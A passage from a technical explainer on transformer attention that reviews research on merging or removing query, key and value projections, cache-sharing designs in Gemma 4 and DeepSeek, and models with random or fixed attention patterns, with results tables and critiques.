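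These results show that a model can predict text almost as well with far fewer connections. But the further training may have replaced the original heads' rules with others, so the results don't establish which rules those heads followed. Draye and colleagues left open whether applying a penalty from the start of a language model's training would give different or simpler circuits.

### What a head's name can claim

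Saying that a head "does" one thing implies that it behaves that way on certain texts, that the model depends on it there, that it does little else, and that other heads don't do the same job. Patching and ablation can give good evidence for the first two claims. The last two don't always hold. The line-width head does more than one thing, and more than one head in the 67-million-parameter model attends to the previous token.

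Some heads' names describe more of their behaviour than others. Copy suppression accounts for most of the effect of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, which supports using it as a description of the whole head. Finding the next item in a sequence accounts for less than half of the benefit from the successor head in Pythia, so "successor head" describes only one of its behaviours. Most named heads have no comparable measurement, so it is safest to treat their names as descriptions of what they do on the task where researchers found them.

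The same caution applies to queries and keys, because a head with several behaviours can have a query that works like a search term on one text and identifies only a position on another. Researchers can be more precise by naming the pair of query and key directions that matters, the distance, and the texts they tested. They still need to vary the input, because the features behind the year behaviour gave no reason to expect a difference between 1986 and 1987.

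## Do transformers need three separate projections?

A transformer trained with two projections can predict text almost as well as one trained with three. This counts against the last of the five claims, but it doesn't show that the third projection does nothing in a model that has it. Retraining without a projection can't show what that projection does in an ordinary model, because other weights can learn to perform the same function.

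### Merging two projections, or all three

Kayyam, Madan Gopal and Lewis (2026), in *Do Transformers Need Three Projections?*, trained models from scratch that shared one matrix between keys and values, between queries and keys, or among all three. Their smallest models reordered lists of digits, others classified small pictures, and the language models had 300 million parameters and were trained on about 10 billion tokens. The table gives percentage accuracy for two of the list tasks and two sets of pictures, and prediction error for text.

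| Shared matrix | Reverse a list | Swap its halves | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Text loss | Text perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9 | 52.4 | 43.0 | 33.1 | 1.63 | 5.11 |
| Keys and values | 51.0 | 51.1 | 42.8 | 33.4 | 1.66 | 5.27 |
| Queries and keys | 47.5 | 47.1 | 44.7 | 33.9 | 1.68 | 5.36 |
| All three | 29.5 | 30.7 | 42.3 | 38.1 | 1.86 | 6.41 |

Sharing keys and values raised perplexity by 3.1%, and sharing queries and keys raised it by 4.9%. Sharing all three raised it by 25.4%, far more than the two separate increases combined. A likely reason is that a head with a single projection attends most to positions whose vectors resemble its own and returns those vectors, which add little to what its own position already has.

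On image tasks, no variant lost much performance. The single-projection variant did best on Tiny ImageNet, though Kayyam and colleagues trained each model only once on that dataset. Attention to similar patches is common in vision transformers, so limiting a head to favouring similarity may do less harm there.

The list results are harder to interpret because these models trained for only two passes through the data. Even the ordinary transformer got barely half the digits right when reversing a list, so the low scores may reflect slow learning more than inability. All the variants scored about 99% on copying a list and on subtracting each digit from 9, tasks that don't require moving information between positions.

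At 1.2 billion parameters, Kayyam and colleagues trained the version with shared keys and values but neither of the other two. Its perplexity was 5.128, compared with 5.004 for the ordinary model, an increase of 2.5%. The increase may shrink as models grow, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The two models averaged 36.0% and 36.4% on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, but these results add little because the ordinary model did only about as well as guessing on two of the tests, scoring 26% on one with four options per question and 50% on one with two.

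### How one vector can be both key and value

Induction heads seem to need separate keys and values, since the key has to record the previous token and the value the current one. But a single vector can hold both. Suppose its first half, p_j, encodes the previous token and its second half, c_j, the current one. The query uses only the first half:

k_j = v_j = (p_j, c_j),  q_i = (a_i, 0),  q_i · k_j = a_i · p_j

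The head then averages both halves, and W_O discards the first half. In the "Nathan" example, the head would still match on "N" and return "athan". But a vector of 64 numbers now has to hold two kinds of information, which leaves less room for each. That would explain a small drop in performance, although Kayyam and colleagues did not check whether their models divide the vector this way.

They explain this by saying that keys and values are already alike in ordinary models. In trained models, they report a cosine similarity of 0.73 between the key and value matrices, compared with 0.42 for query and key and 0.31 for query and value. This is weak evidence if the cosine compares the matrices entry by entry. Because their language models add position to the embeddings, multiplying the keys by an invertible matrix and adjusting the queries to compensate could change the cosine without affecting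 the models' behaviour.

Experiments that damage trained models suggest that values are the hardest of the three to replace. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) reconstructed half of the key heads in Llama 3.1 8B from other heads, which lowered accuracy on math problems by only 2 percentage points. Reconstructing values did more harm. *Q-First* (2026) reduced the query and key matrices of a released model from a width of 1,024 to rank 48, which raised prediction error by 1.92 bits per byte of text. Reducing the value matrix to the same rank raised the error by 4.62 bits per byte.

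Kayyam and colleagues conclude from retraining that the value projection is less critical than people assume. The two results are compatible because a model with a separate value matrix comes to depend on it, while a model without one learns to put the same information in its keys.

### Does merging queries and keys remove direction?

When queries and keys share one matrix, the score from token A to token B equals the score from B to A. Kayyam and colleagues attribute the 4.9% degradation from merging them to this loss of direction. But in a language model, the causal mask lets only the later token attend to the earlier one, so the model uses just one of the two scores for any pair of positions. They make this point themselves when they explain why they tried a remedy for symmetry on lists and pictures but not on text.

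The mask doesn't fully restore the asymmetry, because the same two tokens can appear in either order in different texts. If the tokens' states are the same, a merged head must give the same score when "is" attends back to "it" in "it is" as when "it" attends back to "is" in "is it".

A merged head can also favour only similar states, so a country's query cannot lower the scores of that country's cities. SS (2026) derived this limit algebraically in *Your Query Is My Key* but did not train a merged model to measure its effect on performance.

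Such a head also has difficulty attending more to another token than to the current one. If z_i = W x_i serves as both query and key, the current token scores |z_i|² before scaling and the previous token scores at most |z_i| |z_(i−1)|, so the previous token can score higher only if its vector is longer. A head that preferred the previous token everywhere would need each vector to be shorter than the one before it. Kayyam and colleagues found that tokens attended strongly to themselves, but rescaling those scores brought no consistent improvement. Since induction usually relies on a previous-token head, the difficulty of attending to the previous token could account for part of the loss on text, but their experiments don't separate this effect from the loss of direction.

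The explanation fits the results better on the list tasks, which have no mask. With merged queries and keys, adding a term that encoded which of two positions came first raised the average over five tasks from 72.4% to 76.1%, slightly above the ordinary model's 75.8%. With a single projection for all three roles, the same term raised the average from 65.1% to 70.0%, still below the ordinary model, so symmetry was not the single-projection model's only problem.

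SS proposes halving the number of query and key matrices, without making the scores symmetric, by having each head use its own matrix for queries and the next head's matrix for keys. The last head uses the first head's matrix for its keys. In small models that predicted text one character at a time, the loss was 1.715 with shared matrices and 1.705 with separate ones, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. Recall was less reliable. In one test, the model read eight pairs of symbols and had to give the partner of one of them. With 16 heads and long training, accuracy was 8% with shared matrices and 97% with separate ones. With 32 heads and ten pairs, shared matrices did better, reaching 64% compared with 5% for separate ones, but their results varied widely between runs.

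### Removing the query matrix

Karbevski and Mijoski kept W_K and W_V separate and removed W_Q altogether. Their theorem starts from the fact that an attention layer uses its input only through the queries, keys and values. Stack the query matrices of all the heads into one square matrix W_Q, suppose that it is invertible, and rewrite every state as x′ = W_Q x. Then

q = x′,  k = W_K W_Q⁻¹ x′,  v = W_V W_Q⁻¹ x′

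The layer computes the same result without a query matrix. Each head uses its own slice of the state as its query, and the rest of the model has to read and write the state in the new coordinates.

In a model without normalisation, this always works for one layer. Doing it for every layer at once is harder, because each layer needs its own coordinates but the residual stream uses the same coordinates throughout. The theorem covers two special cases. In one, the model adds a layer's input back to its output for attention layers but not for feedforward layers, so the feedforward layers can translate between coordinates. In the other, all layers have identical weights and so need the same coordinates. Ordinary transformers fit neither case, and they also normalise their states.

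Karbevski and Mijoski therefore tested the idea on ordinary GPT-style models, with normalisation and the usual residual stream. The models had 12 layers with 12 heads each and trained on 29.5 billion tokens of web text. The parameter counts exclude the embeddings.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.95 | 2.944 |
| No query matrix | 77.88 | 2.944 |
| Standard, with smaller feedforward layers | 77.88 | 2.955 |
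| No query matrix, with larger feedforward layers | 84.95 | 2.929 |

Removing W_Q did not raise the loss, while removing the same number of parameters from the feedforward layers raised it slightly. But the comparison isn't entirely even. The models without W_Q used half the usual scale for attention scores, and the researchers tuned their peak learning rates to about three to four times the standard value, while the standard models kept that value. The researchers also ran each configuration only once, so loss differences of about 0.01 may not be reliable.

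In a model without W_Q, each head's queries are slices of the residual stream, so earlier layers must write whatever the head should match on into those slices. W_K can still read different information, so one token can attend strongly to another without the reverse being true. The head worked by hand has this form. Its W_Q leaves states unchanged, yet it attends to a state orthogonal to its own.

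The query matrix may be dispensable because it is linear, so neighbouring layers can absorb it. *Beyond Linearity in Attention Projections* (Karbevski, 2026) replaced it with a small nonlinear network of about the same size and added the network's output to the state to form the query. Loss fell by 2.4% and perplexity by 6.8%, and the model comfortably beat one with 12.5% more parameters outside the embeddings. A nonlinear query projection can therefore help a model even when a linear one doesn't.

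### Keys as values in Gemma 4

Google has released large models that reuse keys as values. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, which cites Kayyam and colleagues for the idea, the 12-, 26- and 31-billion-parameter models do this in their global layers but keep separate values in their local layers. The two smallest models keep separate values in every layer and instead save memory by reusing keys and values across layers.

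The report describes the design as "values = keys", but the two vectors aren't identical. Bainsla (2026), in *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once*, sets out the calculation. If y is the output of the key projection, then

v = y / rms(y),  k = RoPE(w ⊙ v)

Here rms(y) is the root-mean-square size of y's entries, and w is a learned list of multipliers. RoPE rotates only 128 of the 512 entries. In the other 384, the key is the value with each entry rescaled, and rescaling the query instead would give the same dot product, because q · (w ⊙ v) = (q ⊙ w) · v. The main difference between key and value is therefore that part of the key encodes position, and a token's key can be calculated from its value and position.

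Leaving position out of the value seems to be a good choice. *Memory Attention* (2026), which builds values from keys plus an added memory term, compared reusing keys from before and after rotation and chose the unrotated keys. Its results suggest that rotation, which helps with matching, isn't needed in the content a head returns.

The partial rotation also determines how much memory the design saves. Storing the value and the rotated part of the key takes 640 numbers per token instead of 1,024, which is the 37.5% reduction Google reports. The open serving software that Bainsla checked still stored both vectors in full. A prototype stored the shared part only once, which cut the memory for a request by a factor of 1.34 to 1.40 over all layers, for texts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens.

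*Keyless Attention* (2026) makes the same saving by instead dropping the key projection and computing scores from the values. In a three-billion-parameter model, perplexity rose 3.9%, from 24.83 to 25.80, which is close to Kayyam and colleagues' figure for shared keys and values. But the model was trained on only a billion tokens, very few for its size.

### Sharing and compressing the cache

Many large language models instead save memory by sharing keys and values between query heads. Grouped-query attention shares them between several heads, and multi-query attention shares them between all the heads in a layer. Kayyam and colleagues compared both methods with merging keys and values. The cache savings in the table are for the smaller models.

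| Change | Cache saved | Perplexity increase, 300 million | Perplexity increase, 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge keys and values | 50% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| Four heads share keys and values | 75% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| All heads share keys and values | 94% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| All heads share one merged vector | 97% | 4.8% | 4.2% |

Sharing keys and values between heads saved more memory than merging keys with values, and it did less harm. At the larger size, the model with one set of keys and values for all heads also had fewer parameters than the model that merged keys with values. These models benefited more from having separate keys and values than from giving each head its own set.

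The Chinese company DeepSeek first compressed its cache without merging keys and values. According to Kayyam and colleagues, DeepSeek-V2 stores one short vector per token and uses two different matrices to expand it into a key and a value when a head needs them.

DeepSeek has since merged the key and value roles as well. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters in which each cache entry is a weighted average over several tokens and serves as both key and value for every query head in the layer. A key in this design doesn't describe a single token, so it no longer resembles a dictionary headword.

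These entries include a rotated part, which brings position into the values. Write c_j for an entry before rotation and R_j for the rotation at position j. To keep the output from depending on absolute positions, the model turns it back by the query's own position, i:

R_(−i) Σ_j a_ij R_j c_j = Σ_j a_ij R_(j−i) c_j

What a head returns then depends partly on how far away it found it, which isn't true of ordinary values under RoPE.

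DeepSeek-V4 still has some separate keys. In one of its two kinds of compressed attention, an extra set of small queries and keys first selects which entries the main heads may attend to. These keys are used only for that selection. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) goes further in sharing by using the same long-range keys and values in several layers.

### Random weights and fixed patterns

Some researchers have removed more than one matrix, either by not training the queries and keys or by preventing them from affecting attention. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, replaced each head's attention pattern in BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa with its average over many texts, so that the heads attended to the same positions whatever the words were. They left the models' other weights unchanged and trained a small classifier on the resulting states.

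Replacing the attention patterns of all heads with fixed averages lowered scores on six language tasks by an average of 8%, and replacing half of the heads usually made little difference. The loss varied widely by task. In the smaller RoBERTa model, the score for labelling parts of speech stayed at 0.93, while the score for judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 0.47 to 0.31. About 90% of the averaged patterns put much of their weight on the token itself or its neighbours, which a fixed pattern can do as well as a learned query. None of the six tasks required finding a particular item in a long text. Better models lost more, so the 8% average is a poor guide to today's much stronger models.

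Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, retrained small Llama-style models in two restricted versions. In one, W_Q and W_K kept their random starting values while everything else learned. In the other, the attention pattern was random and the same for every text. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except in the last two rows, where lower is better.

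| Task | Ordinary model | Random W_Q and W_K | Fixed random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the partner of an item in a list of pairs | 100 | 97.0 | 11.2 |
| Follow a chain of repeated tokens | 99.99 | 96.7 | 48.6 |
| Add two ten-digit numbers | 98.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Judge whether a review is positive | 90.6 | 90.9 | 92.6 |
| Memorise random pairs | 100 | 69 | 67 |
| Loss on Wikipedia text | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
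| Loss on educational web text | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |

A fixed pattern was enough for addition and for judging reviews, but not for the first two tasks, where the right place to attend changes with every text. Retrieval got worse quickly as the lists grew longer. Random query and key matrices did far better on these tasks because their queries and keys still vary with the words. Dong and colleagues found a previous-token head and an induction head in a model with these random matrices. Training could not adjust the two matrices, but it could adjust the embeddings and other weights so that the matrices produced useful scores from the states.

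This model's losses correspond to perplexities 34% higher than the ordinary model's on Wikipedia and 12% higher on web text, several times the increase from merging keys and values. Dong and colleagues' description of it as competitive on ordinary text is therefore generous. With a fixed pattern, perplexity was more than two and a half times the ordinary model's on both datasets.
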